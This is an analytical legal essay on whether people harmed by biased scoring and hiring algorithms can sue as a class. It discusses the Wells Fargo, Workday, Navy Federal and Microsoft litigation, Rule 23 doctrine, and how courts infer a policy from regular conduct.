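In March 2022, Wells Fargo's own analysts found that the credit-scoring model gave disproportionately low scores to applicants in four of the five legally protected groups they studied, as Levitt and colleagues reported from documents in the case. The study did not identify the four groups. The analysts traced the effect mainly to the age of an applicant's other credit lines, signs that the applicant had sought more credit in the past six months, and debts 90 days overdue. The bank decided that these were legitimate signs of creditworthiness and kept the model. According to its filings, the changes it had considered did little to reduce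 the disparities, created new ones or made the model perform unacceptably.

The two sides disagreed mainly on the second point. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Dennis Ellis, said that the ratings "were treated like a gold star or a scarlet letter". Wells Fargo said that the model only sorted applicants by credit strength, so that more skilled underwriters got the riskier files. An expert could have tested this by comparing applicants just above and just below the line between two risk classes. Their finances would be almost identical, so if the bank refused those below the line much more often, the class itself would be the likely reason. The expert could also have recalculated every score without the three criteria and counted how many applicants changed class. Together, the two results would give an estimate of how many refusals the scorecard had added. Judge Posner thought a court could determine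 that kind of increase for all of Merrill Lynch's brokers at once.

After the ruling, Ellis insisted that the regression "showed that Wells Fargo's use of its own credit scoring model was discriminatory", according to National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*. That overstates the result, because the regression Judge Donato described measured approvals, which came at the end of a process with several steps. The plaintiffs had a better reply in *Stockwell*, which Judge Donato did not discuss. If the software did not cause the gap, everyone's claim fails together, so whether it did is a common question.

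That reply works well for the scorecard, which is short and which the bank applied the same way to every loan of a given kind, so a case about the scorecard alone might have gone better. The reply works badly for "CORE/ECS" as a whole. Even if class members learned that something among its thousands of rules had caused part of the gap, most still would not know whether it had affected them.

Judge Donato's order is also open to criticism for faulting the plaintiffs because they had no evidence of how the system might have caused disparities "on the basis of suspect factors". A factor need not be suspect to have a disparate impact, and lenders ordinarily consider the age of someone's credit lines. Whether the bank was justified in considering it comes up later, as a defense, and the answer would probably be the same for everyone.

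Wells Fargo also attributed the disparities to inequality in society at large, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Class certification denied in mortgage discrimination lawsuit against Wells Fargo* (2025). *Griggs* is a partial answer to that argument. Black workers in that case did worse on the company's tests partly because they had gone to inferior segregated schools, but the company still lost because it had made the tests a condition of the job. A lender's scorecard can likewise turn existing inequality into loan refusals. But the plaintiffs in *Griggs* could identify the requirement that had this effect.

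The losing side has fourteen days to ask an appeals court for permission to appeal a certification ruling. Ellis said that his team was weighing its options, but Law360's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, a list of its coverage of the case, shows nothing after the denial. There seems to have been no appeal. (The $110 million settlement in Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo's $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026) ended a separate suit by shareholders.)

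The applicants can still sue individually. Stempel reported for Reuters that the plaintiffs had thought a class might recover billions of dollars. They had spent at least $3 million on experts by the time they lost, according to National Mortgage News, and hardly anyone a bank has turned down for a mortgage could spend that much alone.

### Microsoft's calibration meetings

A company can require everyone to follow the same procedure and still leave the decisions to individual managers. The clearest example is the Ninth Circuit's *Katherine Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp* (2019). More than 8,600 women in over 8,000 positions wanted to challenge how Microsoft decided raises and promotions. Managers throughout the company took part in what it called Calibration Meetings, and later People Discussions. The court held that these meetings did not give the women a common claim, because managers had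 broad discretion over both how they ran them and what they decided.

At an earlier hearing, the women's lawyer, Kelly Dermody, had argued that managers had too little uniform guidance. The trial judge, James Robart, replied that she had just told him "there's no commonality because there's no common criteria", according to BloombergQuint's *Microsoft Judge Sees `Fatal' Flaw in Women's Group Bias Case*. The women needed a common standard to sue as a class, but they were complaining that managers didn't have one.

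Their supporters thought Judge Robart had paid too little attention to what the women had in common. The Impact Fund (2018), a civil rights organization, argued in a brief with 31 other groups that the same company-wide policies controlled everyone's pay and promotion. The women did 90% of their work in Washington State and 72% at Microsoft's headquarters, so they were much less scattered than Wal-Mart's employees. The groups also criticized the judge for counting the women's declarations, one for every 959 class members, instead of asking what they showed about how the policies worked.

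One of those declarations described a manager who lowered a woman's rating because she and the women on her team didn't smile enough. This shows bias getting into the procedure, but it also illustrates the problem, since there is no particular reason to think other managers rated people by their smiles.

*Moussouris* is not a strong precedent, because the decision is unpublished and the Ninth Circuit reviewed only whether Judge Robart had abused his discretion. But it helps show what kind of software would create a common claim. Microsoft provided the meetings in which its managers applied their own standards. A model that grades applications applies a standard of its own, so plaintiffs can fairly distinguish *Moussouris*. Software that only collects applications and sorts them by criteria each employer chooses is more like the meetings, and Workday would like the court to see its products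 that way.

### Workday's answer to the class

In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for class actions and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Some of its arguments would stand even if the plaintiffs had perfect data, while others are about what the plaintiffs have failed to collect so far.

Workday's broadest argument, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so Workday contends that a court could decide only job by job whether it had acted as an employer's agent. The plaintiffs can answer that they are challenging the scoring, which comes before the recruiter's choice, and that employers can delegate that step to Workday without delegating the whole decision. This is a decent answer on agency, but it leaves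 the same causation problem as in the Wells Fargo case, because if recruiters make the final choice, the plaintiffs have to show that the scores affect it.

Workday also objects that the plaintiffs are challenging three different features, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, which two companies built and trained on different data. This is a serious objection to a single class covering all three. Fetch, which searches for past applicants, is the hardest to include. Unlike an applicant whom Candidate Skills Match rates "low", someone whom Fetch overlooks may never have heard of the job she lost a chance at. The plaintiffs could answer with a separate class for each feature, or with evidence that all three disfavor the same people.

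Each customer decides whether to turn the features on and how to configure them. Workday said the applicants were "dissimilar in virtually all the ways that matter" (Mealey's, *Workday Says AI-Hiring Suit Inappropriate For Collective Action*, 2025). Judge Lin nonetheless let them proceed together at the first stage (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In *The Class Action Implications of AI-Driven Decisions*, the economic consultancy Secretariat says customization could mean there is no common policy at all, especially if each employer's model learns from its own hiring history. Secretariat also suggests the plaintiffs' best reply, that whether there is a common policy is an empirical question, which an economist with access to a model could test on invented applicants. If employers keep retraining their models, though, it may be impossible to reconstruct the version that scored a particular person.

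A single model can also disfavor members of the same group based on different signals. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, according to the Black Information Network, a radio news service. Most Black applicants did not attend Morehouse, so if a model reacted only to that name, few others could share Mobley's claim. The plaintiffs need to show that it reacts to many such signals, so that people with different résumés have the same complaint.

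### Gaps in the *Mobley* record

When Judge Lin allowed the age collective in 2025, a Workday spokesperson dismissed the ruling as one that "relies on allegations, not evidence", as KEYT reported. Workday now argues that the evidence still hasn't arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, it makes four main points:

1. For the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
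2. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.
3. The expert declined to give an opinion on causation.
4. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The first point could remove many people from the collective without affecting the theory. Judge Lin defined the group as people whom the AI had processed, which excludes anyone it never processed. Those people are hard to identify because employers hold most of the records, and the court has twice refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday therefore benefits from missing information that it had no duty to supply. The plaintiffs can fairly complain about this, but a similar argument about what the bank didn't know failed to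 help the Wells Fargo plaintiffs.

The missing age data is more damaging because the collective's claim is about age, but the plaintiffs could fix this with better evidence and without changing their theory. An expert could estimate applicants' ages from graduation years and work histories, although some applicants leave dates off. The expert could also test the software on invented résumés.

The declarations behind Workday's comparison of employers describe what happened to individuals but don't measure how often it happened. They therefore give little support to the argument that the software isn't to blame because people fared equally badly where it was switched off. With about one offer for every thirteen applications, rejection is the normal result everywhere. Someone who sent ten applications to employers with a feature on and ten to employers with it off should expect mostly rejections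 from both, even if the feature cut her chances by a third. The people who joined the suit are also unlikely to be a fair sample of applicants, because those who found jobs easily had little reason to join.

Workday's comparison does weaken one of the plaintiffs' arguments. They have relied on long runs of rejections, beginning with Mobley's hundred or more, to suggest that an automatic process was involved. If they had the same experience at hundreds of employers that weren't using the features, a run of rejections is very weak evidence about the features' effect. A proper comparison would test whether the gap between older and younger applicants' success rates is larger where a feature is on. If the gap were just as large where the features were off, the plaintiffs' case would be much weaker. Nobody can calculate the gap without knowing the applicants' ages.

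The closest parallel to the Wells Fargo case is that the expert did not address causation. Judge Lin doesn't have to follow Judge Donato, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind another, and Judge Donato's "robust causality" standard comes from housing law. But disparate-impact plaintiffs in employment cases must also show that the practice caused the disparity, and under Rule 23 they need evidence that they can prove this for the whole class.

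Judge Donato's reasoning is less useful to Workday against the age collective than against the proposed classes. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs had relied on *Heath v. Google* (2018), in which another judge of the court let an age collective continue. Judge Donato did not follow it because the standard for collectives is easier to satisfy than the one for damages classes. However, the collective's age claim is the one that the Workday plaintiffs' expert had no data to analyze.

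## The view that a model can be common for some purposes and not for others

A court can let a group sue for an order to change a model and still make each member prove her own losses. Under both positions so far, the court would instead decide once, for the whole case, whether the model is common.

If the grading model deprives older applicants of 12,000 As and Bs, as in the earlier example, a judge can order the employer to fix it without knowing which applicants lost those grades, but she needs to know that to award back pay.

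Judge Posner divided the Merrill Lynch brokers' case in much this way, but the brokers were challenging policies that everyone could read. In *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union* (2026), a federal appeals court did the same in a case about an algorithm that the plaintiffs had never seen.

### Nine borrowers and one algorithm

Navy Federal is the largest credit union in the United States, with 13 million members from the military and military families. On 14 December 2023, CNN reported that Navy Federal had approved more than 75% of White applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022 and less than 50% of Black applicants. The public data omit applicants' credit scores and cash deposits, so CNN couldn't determine how much of the gap reflected credit risk. Laquita Oliver sued three days later, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. Navy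 Federal Credit Union*. Other borrowers also sued, and the court combined the cases.

The nine remaining plaintiffs were a varied group. Eight were Black and one was Latina. They lived in five states and had applied for at least four kinds of loan, including mortgages backed by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). One reported an income of several hundred thousand dollars a year and another $80,000. Navy Federal had denied loans to eight of them and charged the ninth a higher interest rate.

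The plaintiffs alleged that a "semi-automated underwriting process" connected their cases. Every applicant filled out the same form, and some of the answers could act as proxies for race. Navy Federal then ran the data through its own algorithm and kept the variables and weights secret. The plaintiffs wanted to represent every minority applicant since 2018 whom Navy Federal had refused, charged more or kept waiting longer than comparable applicants. The Wells Fargo borrowers had first proposed nearly the same class.

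In May 2024 Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let the nine plaintiffs pursue disparate impact claims individually, but struck the class allegations before they had obtained any evidence about the algorithm. At the hearing she had compared the applicants to "apples, oranges, grapefruits and bananas". Duane Morris' *Virginia Federal Court Rejects Class Claims In Navy Discrimination Suit* (2024) summarizes her reasoning that each application was too individual for a class action to save effort.

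### Why the borrowers could seek an order but not damages

On 9 February 2026, the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and four nearby states, voted two to one to reverse part of her ruling. Judge Toby Heytens wrote for the majority that a judge may reject a class this early only if the complaint shows that the class fails Rule 23 as a matter of law.

The damages class did fail. The majority pointed to the five states, the different loans and outcomes, a class period with no end date, and a demand for compensatory, statutory and punitive damages for every member. It concluded that individual questions would so plainly outweigh the common ones that no evidence about the algorithm could save the class. Judge Heytens called this "the unusual case" in which a court could tell this from the complaint alone.

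The class seeking an order under Rule 23(b)(2) didn't have to show predominance, so the differences between borrowers mattered much less. It still had to show commonality, and the majority found three questions in the complaint that might provide it:

1. Does Navy Federal use a single algorithm on every applicant, whatever the loan?
2. Does that algorithm, and not something else, cause the racial disparities?
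3. Does Navy Federal have a justification for using it that would defeat everyone's claim?

The questions about cause and justification fit *Dukes* well, because an answer either way would affect every borrower's claim. The question about a single algorithm fits less well. If the answer is no, the borrowers turn out to have had nothing in common, but they don't all lose. It makes sense to count it as a common question at this stage only because Navy Federal knew the answer and the plaintiffs couldn't find out. Judge Heytens cited earlier cases in which appeals courts had sent plaintiffs back to gather evidence for that reason.

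He also quoted the sentence from *Falcon* about biased tests, as Judge Lin had in *Mobley*. But he accepted that the evidence might later show the process was neither uniform nor discriminatory. The Wells Fargo borrowers had already reached the evidence stage, and what they had called one underwriting system turned out to be several pieces of software.

Commonality and predominance are easily confused. In the Navy Federal case, the court upheld the refusal of a damages class because individual questions would outweigh the common ones. CU Times' *Virginia's Fourth Circuit Judges Split Ruling in Navy Federal's Discrimination Case* (2026) reported that the refusal was upheld partly because the claims lacked "sufficient commonality". If the claims had lacked commonality, the class seeking an order would have failed too.

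### Judge Richardson's dissent

Judge Julius Richardson would have thrown out both classes. He agreed that people who take the same evenly applied test have a common claim, but the plaintiffs' reference to "the algorithm", in the singular, did not convince him that Navy Federal had such a test. He noticed that they had elsewhere written of "underwriting algorithms or machine learning programs". They also hadn't explained what information the algorithm used besides the form, what it did with that information, or how its results affected the loan officers, who had discretion over approvals. Any disparity might have come from the officers, which would make the case similar to *Dukes*.

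Judge Richardson anticipated the natural reply that the borrowers were vague because Navy Federal was secretive. In his view, plaintiffs get evidence at this stage to prove the class they have alleged, and may not use it to look for one. That would be fair if the borrowers could have learned more by trying harder, but a borrower receives a decision and never sees the formula. If she must describe the formula before she can ask for it, a lender can avoid class actions by keeping it secret. The majority's approach also has a drawback, because any plaintiff can write "algorithm" in the singular and the defendant then has to pay for the search for evidence.

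Judge Richardson also used the plaintiffs' own statistics against them. CNN had found that Navy Federal approved 48% of Black applicants for conventional mortgages but 72% of Black applicants for VA loans. He thought this strongly suggested that Navy Federal used different processes for the two. The figures are weak evidence of that, because a single algorithm that took the type of loan into account could produce them too. The comparison also covers only Black applicants. Finding out whether the racial disparity varied by loan type would require the White approval rate for VA loans too.

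His figures on different minority groups are more of a problem for the class. For conventional mortgages, Navy Federal approved 56% of Hispanic applicants and 69% of Asian ones, against 77% of White ones. Federal economists studying loans across all credit unions found that in 2021, Black borrowers who refinanced to change their rate or term paid interest rates 0.017 percentage points higher than similar White borrowers, while Asian borrowers paid rates 0.036 points lower. The plaintiffs alleged that Navy Federal's loans dominated the credit union figures.

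He was most persuasive about the applicants who had waited longer. A formula that estimates whether someone will repay has no obvious effect on how quickly staff process applications, and none of the nine plaintiffs had complained of delay. These are good reasons to exclude the delayed applicants from the class, but not to refuse a class to the borrowers whom Navy Federal turned down.

### The trade groups and the Supreme Court

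America's Credit Unions, the Mortgage Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had supported Navy Federal in the Chamber's *Motion for Leave to file Amicus Brief*. They argued that the case involved different loan products with different underwriting standards and plaintiffs in different situations, according to the summary in the Chamber's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union*. The African American Credit Union Coalition also filed a brief supporting Navy Federal. The majority gave great weight to the differences between borrowers when it rejected the damages class. But whether the products had separate underwriting standards was a question of fact that the plaintiffs had not yet had a chance to investigate.

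In April 2026 Navy Federal Credit Union asked the Supreme Court for more time to petition for review. It planned to argue that the borrowers' allegations were too weak to justify gathering evidence about a class, and that the Fourth Circuit's ruling conflicted with a First Circuit decision. Judge Heytens had cited a First Circuit case to support his approach. Chief Justice Roberts extended the deadline to 9 June (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 25A1132*, 2026). It is unclear whether Navy Federal then filed a petition. The Chamber's list of developments ends with the February ruling, which sent the case back to Virginia.

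### Ways of dividing a case

Rule 23(b)(2) is the simplest way to separate injunctions from damages. The defendant must have acted "on grounds that apply generally to the class", and in *Dukes* the Supreme Court added that the remedy must be indivisible, meaning a court could grant it only to everyone or to no one. A single grading model fits this description well, since an employer can hardly correct the weights for one applicant and not for the next. Software that each customer configures fits less well, because if one customer's settings cause the problem, a court could order that customer to change them without affecting anyone else.

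Rule 23(c)(4) goes further by letting a court certify a class for particular issues. A judge could certify only the question of whether the model lowers grades because of age, and each applicant could then rely on the answer in her own claim for money. Appeals courts disagree about when this is proper. In *Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996), the Fifth Circuit held that common questions must predominate over individual ones in the claim as a whole. Otherwise, it reasoned, a judge could satisfy the predominance requirement in any case by removing individual questions until only common ones remained.

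The Sixth Circuit took the opposite view in *Martin v. Behr Dayton Thermal Products* (2018). Residents of a neighborhood in Dayton, Ohio, blamed several companies for contaminating their groundwater. The court let them try seven issues together, including the companies' role in the contamination, although each resident would still have to prove her own injury. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lin, had accepted this use of issue classes in *Valentino v. Carter-Wallace* (1996), though it rejected the class in that case. Plaintiffs with good evidence about a model but losses that vary from person to person would therefore do better in California than in Texas.

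Courts can also create subclasses under Rule 23(c)(5), each of which must satisfy Rule 23 by itself. Subclasses would address several of Judge Richardson's objections. One could cover applicants refused conventional mortgages and another applicants refused VA loans. Black and Asian borrowers could also have separate representatives, and they might need them because, if Asian borrowers do pay slightly less than similar White borrowers for some loans, an order to equalize prices would raise their prices on those loans.

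Finally, a court can try liability before damages. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court approved a trial in two stages. Once the government had proved that an employer regularly discriminated, the court would presume that each affected applicant had lost out because of discrimination, and the employer would have to prove otherwise. Judge Lin has suggested a similar order for *Mobley* but has not decided who would have to prove what in the final stage.

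Dividing a trial can violate the Seventh Amendment, which prevents a second jury from reconsidering what the first one decided. In *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), a trial judge wanted one jury to decide whether makers of blood products had been negligent toward hemophiliacs who caught HIV, and other juries to decide the individual claims. Judge Posner himself stopped the plan, partly because the later juries would have had to decide some of the same issues again. The problem is smaller for a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, which a judge decides without a jury. It could matter more in *Oliver*, because people who claim damages under the Fair Housing Act can ask for a jury.

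### The risk that Arizona's prisoners shared

All of these tools require at least one common question. When a model harms only some of the people it judges, plaintiffs might base that question on the risk of harm that all of them faced. *Parsons v. Ryan* (2014) is the main precedent for this approach.

Thirteen prisoners and a disability rights organization sued the officials who ran Arizona's prisons, on behalf of about 33,000 inmates. They challenged ten statewide health care practices, such as employing too few medical staff and pulling teeth that a dentist could have saved. The officials replied that bad medical care is an individual matter, since one prisoner may wait months for a cancer diagnosis while another never falls ill.

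The Ninth Circuit held that the prisoners had a common claim. The Eighth Amendment forbids officials to ignore a substantial risk of serious harm, so exposing a prisoner to the risk can itself violate his rights. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Helling v. McKinney* (1993), when it let a prisoner who wasn't yet sick sue over smoke from a cellmate who smoked five packs a day. The inmates in *Parsons* might suffer anything from no harm to death, but the court thought each practice was either lawful or unlawful for every inmate. The trial court had also relied on reports from four experts, internal documents and the prisoners' own declarations, so the plaintiffs' claim had much more support than the complaint in *Oliver*.

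Suppose a grading model wrongly gives a C or D to 5% of well-qualified younger applicants and 9% of well-qualified older ones. Most of these older applicants still get the grade they deserve, just as most prisoners may go a year without needing a doctor. Can all of these older applicants complain of the extra four percentage points of risk?

The comparison is closer than it may seem in employment, because Title VII forbids an employer to classify applicants in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive" anyone of employment opportunities because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. A practice can therefore be unlawful because it tends to deprive people of opportunities. Judge Lin's view that applicants are injured once a biased system scores them, whether or not they would have got the job, is close to the reasoning in *Parsons*. The argument is harder to make about lending, because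 the Fair Housing Act doesn't contain the phrase "tend to deprive".

Even in employment, an error rate isn't unlawful by itself. A model that misgraded 9% of all applicants would be less accurate but would probably discriminate against nobody. The applicants have to challenge the difference between 9% and 5% and show that they all faced it. In *Parsons*, a shortage of doctors put the whole prison at risk because any prisoner could fall ill. But a hiring model might make all its additional errors on people with a long gap in their work history. An older applicant without such a gap would then have faced no additional risk, even though her group has a higher error rate. *Parsons* would therefore support a class of older people with career gaps but not one of older people in general.

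How long someone is exposed to the risk also matters. A prisoner can't choose another prison, and he faces the risk every day until his release. The model may grade an applicant only once, and afterwards it has either misgraded her or not. The reasoning in *Parsons* therefore suits people who will apply again, whom an order would protect. It gives little support to someone seeking compensation for a past rejection. The Supreme Court made nearly the same distinction in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). It held that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent harm, but a risk that never led to harm doesn't by itself justify damages.

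### Objections from both sides

People who think the model is the common policy object that an order does nothing for those the model has already harmed. In theory those people can sue alone, but few will. The federal economists found that Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.13 percentage points more than similar White borrowers for conventional purchase mortgages in 2021. On a $300,000 loan, that is roughly $390 a year, much less than an expert would charge.

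They can also argue that some damages need little individual proof. If an algorithm set the interest rates, an expert might rerun it without the offending factor and calculate every borrower's overcharge in the same way. That wouldn't work for people the lender refused, because their losses depend on what they did next. Six of the nine *Oliver* plaintiffs got loans elsewhere at higher rates. So a court that separates orders from damages may be making the wrong distinction, and a class of overcharged borrowers might deserve both an order and damages. The *Oliver* plaintiffs obscured this by putting refusals, prices and delays into one class.

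A class under Rule 23(b)(2) is also risky for its members, because they have no right to opt out. Judge Richardson warned that someone with a strong claim could lose it because the named plaintiffs brought a different, weaker one.

Defendants object that a smaller class does little to reduce their burden. They must still hand over evidence about how the model works, often at great expense. If they lose, people who sue separately for damages may be able to use the finding against them, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court approved in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). Each person would still have to prove her own loss, but the company could no longer deny that its model discriminated. Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in class actions, said *Oliver* illustrates both how to eliminate classwide claims early and the limits of doing so.

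A better objection for defendants is that plaintiffs who want only an order must still prove commonality. Rule 23 doesn't let a judge accept weaker proof of a common policy just because the remedy seems mild. The borrowers in *Oliver* got past this requirement with allegations, but the *Mobley* plaintiffs no longer can. Judge Lin could certify a class for an order against Workday and refuse one for damages, but she would first need evidence that its software treats applicants in a common way.

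## Whether a policy must be chosen or can be inferred from regular behaviour

Suppose the *Mobley* plaintiffs show that Workday's software marks older applicants down in much the same way everywhere. Workday could still argue that this was nobody's policy, because no engineer wrote a rule about age and no manager approved one. In ordinary speech a policy is something people decide on, and training produced this pattern without anyone deciding on it.

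Plaintiffs look for a policy because it is the usual source of the common question that Rule 23(a)(2) requires, although the rule doesn't contain the word "policy". Whether a tendency nobody chose is enough therefore depends on the law they sue under and on which of two things they call the policy.

### Adopting a model and the model's tendency

The policy could be the organization's decision to use the model. In the grading example, people made that decision on a particular date, and there are probably emails about it. The policy could also be the model's own tendency, which in this example is the four-point gap against older applicants. Nobody chose that gap, and the employer may not know it exists.

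Some claims depend only on the decision to use the model. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. An employer that told nobody has wronged every applicant in the same way, even if the model graded them all fairly.

A disparate-impact claim requires both a practice and an effect. Here the practice is the use of the model, and the effect is the model's tendency. The applicants don't have to argue that an unchosen tendency can be a policy, because liability has never depended on whether the employer chose the effects of its practices. In Griggs v. Duke Power, for example, the Supreme Court held that the company's use of aptitude tests was unlawful even though the company had not chosen their effects.

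Title VII plaintiffs must normally identify which part of a hiring process caused a disparity, but nobody can single out one weight among a trained model's billions as the cause. Under a 1991 amendment, a court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A trained model is a clear example. The provision helps less when plaintiffs challenge a model, a search tool and a recruiter's interview together, since an expert can usually study those separately.

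Claims of intentional discrimination are much harder to prove, because showing a tendency does not establish a motive. Even an employer that knows about the gap may not have the required intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that favored veterans for civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the legislators almost certainly knew whom the law would help. The Supreme Court held that she had to show they acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. Wells Fargo kept its credit-scoring model after its own analysts found disparities, which looks more like acting "in spite of" them.

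Knowledge still matters, because an employer that learns of the gap and keeps the model has made a decision about the gap itself, and that decision applies to every applicant. Rule 23(b)(2) also covers defendants who have "refused to act", and refusing to fix a known tendency fits those words better than being unaware of it.

If the policy is the decision to adopt the software, a suit against one employer is fairly simple, but a suit about many employers is not. Thousands of companies adopted Workday's software at different times and for different reasons, and each decision is a separate policy. To connect them, the *Mobley* plaintiffs have to rely either on Workday's own conduct in building the features and running them for everyone, or on a tendency that appears whichever company is the customer. Judge Lin's phrase "unified policy" does not specify whose use of the system she meant. That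 matters if each employer's settings or data change the result, because Workday's decision to offer the software would then be common to everyone but explain very little about any particular rejection.

### State rules that make use of the system the practice

Two states have written the first candidate into their regulations. California's employment rules on automated-decision systems, in effect since 1 October 2025, define such a system as a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. This covers a grading model even if recruiters are free to ignore its grades. An employer may not use a system that discriminates on a protected ground, unless it has a defense. The rules also treat a firm that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defense.

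New Jersey's disparate-impact rules date from December 2025. They cover housing and lending as well as jobs, which is why mortgage lenders are suing over them. The rules list automated employment decision tools among the practices that can have an unlawful disparate impact. In January 2025, the state's civil rights agency had already taken the position that an employer can be liable for such a tool even if another company developed it and the employer meant no harm.

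These rules make it difficult for an employer to argue that it issued a million separate grades without having a practice, but they don't establish that the practice had the same effect on everyone. A federal court would still apply Rule 23 to a claim under either state's law, and the applicants would still have to prove the gap.

### The truckers' "standard operating procedure"

American courts have inferred policies from conduct for decades, mostly where the defendant denied having one. The classic case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The government accused T.I.M.E.-D.C., a national trucking company, of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its best driving jobs, the long-distance routes. In 1971 the company had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. It had hired all eight Black drivers after the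 litigation began. None of the 374 long-distance drivers at its two Los Angeles terminals was Black.

The government relied on these figures and more than 40 specific incidents, with no written rule to show the court. In one incident, a Black driver in Los Angeles asked about a long-distance job, and his manager answered, "I don't feel that the company is ready for this right now." The justices held that the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure—the regular rather than the unusual practice", and not just isolated, "accidental" or sporadic acts. They found that it had done so.

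A model's tendency seems to pass this test easily because the model's weights are fixed. But *Teamsters* was a case about intentional discrimination, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that proof of motive was "critical", though a court can sometimes infer it from the differences in treatment. Managers at terminals across the country would not have produced 13 minority drivers out of 1,828 by chance, so the regularity suggested that somebody intended the disparity. The same inference fails for a trained model, which can produce a regular disparity that nobody intended. Plaintiffs can use *Teamsters* to show that a practice was regular, but they need other evidence of intent.

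It's also unclear how regular the practice has to be. At T.I.M.E.-D.C., a Black worker who wanted a long-distance route was nearly certain not to get one. In the grading example, on average four older applicants in a hundred lose a good grade because of their graduation year. If "regular" means that members of the group are usually harmed, the model's grading isn't a regular practice. It is one if "regular" means that the same cause operates each time, because an early graduation year lowers the odds of a good grade on every application of the affected kinds. The second reading better fits the justices' contrast between a routine and isolated acts, but they didn't have to choose because the company's record satisfied both readings.

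Under *Teamsters*, once the government proves a regular practice, a judge can, without evidence about any individual worker, order the company to stop it, keep records of later decisions and report to the court. The *Dukes* majority accepted that proving a pattern or practice of discrimination would overlap with proving commonality.

### When a city has a custom

Cities can also have policies that nobody adopted. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting under color of state law. In *Monell v. New York City Dept. of Social Services* (1978), women employed by the city challenged an official policy that made pregnant workers take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a city is liable when its own policy causes the violation, but not merely because it employs someone who broke the law.

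That policy was official, but they added that a "custom" counts too, even if no official body ever approved it. They quoted an earlier opinion about discriminatory practices so "persistent and widespread" that they effectively had the force of law. Law professor Blum (2009) lists an unwritten, long-standing practice of this kind as one of four grounds for holding a city liable, alongside a formally adopted policy.

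Suppose a city buys a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and the model flags immigrants too often. Buying the model was an official decision, and the city applied the model to every claim, so it can't easily compare the model to one rogue employee. But if the model was lawful on its face, courts generally require proof that officials were deliberately indifferent to the danger. A claim of unequal treatment under the Constitution also requires intent, so *Feeney* would again be an obstacle for the residents.

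Customs among people usually take years to form, and courts infer from that time that officials must have known about the practice and tolerated it. A model can make half a million decisions in its first week, so its practice can be widespread before it is "well settled" or anyone has had much chance to notice it. The number of decisions alone therefore shouldn't establish a custom. Courts would do better to ask when the city could have found the pattern in its own records. A city that keeps complete logs could have found it early.

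*Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a case about police stops, shows how plaintiffs can combine statistics with evidence of what officials knew. A federal judge considered 4.4 million stops by thousands of officers, and more than 80% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people. She found the city liable, partly because senior officials had been deliberately indifferent to repeated warnings. Like Wal-Mart's managers, the officers made their own decisions, but pressure from senior officials to make more stops connected those decisions. Although *Monell* governs whether a city is liable, not whether people can sue as a class, and mostly doesn't cover private employers, it is still a useful precedent for finding a policy without identifying its author.

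### The British "provision, criterion or practice"

British law uses a concept closer to a disposition. Under the Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination (roughly equivalent to disparate impact) requires a "provision, criterion or practice" that the defendant applies to everyone and that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The Act doesn't define "provision, criterion or practice".

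In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered whether a single episode could be a practice. Transport for London had dismissed a disabled employee, Mr Ishola, for medical incapacity. According to Employment Cases Update's *Ishola v Transport for London [2020] EWCA Civ 112* (2020), he said that his employer had a practice of requiring him to return to work without properly investigating his grievances. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* explains that he lost because there was no evidence that the employer generally did this or would do so in future.

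Lady Justice Simler reasoned that the words "provision", "criterion" and "practice" all suggest a state of affairs that indicates "how a similar case would be treated if it occurred again" (quoted in Goudie, 2020, *Disability Discrimination*). A practice need not have affected anyone else yet, and a one-off decision can be a practice but isn't necessarily one. She thought it "artificial and wrong" to turn an unfair act into a practice by describing it more abstractly.

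This is nearly the definition of a disposition, and it doesn't mention choice. It also suits a model better than an employer, because a tribunal can only guess what Transport for London would do with the next grievance, while an expert can give a grading model the next application, or the same one a thousand times. If the runs produce a mixture of Bs and Cs, that mixture is how the model would treat a similar case. A single odd grade that never recurs would be like the treatment Mr Ishola complained about.

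Simler also wrote that an employer must justify the practice, not the disadvantage. A practice must be able to apply to people outside the group, or there would be nobody to compare the claimant with. "Reading only the applications that the model graded A or B" meets that requirement, but "marking older applicants down" does not, because it builds the disadvantage into the practice. So although a tendency fits the description of a state of affairs very well, a careful British claimant would name the use of the model as the practice and present the tendency as its effect.

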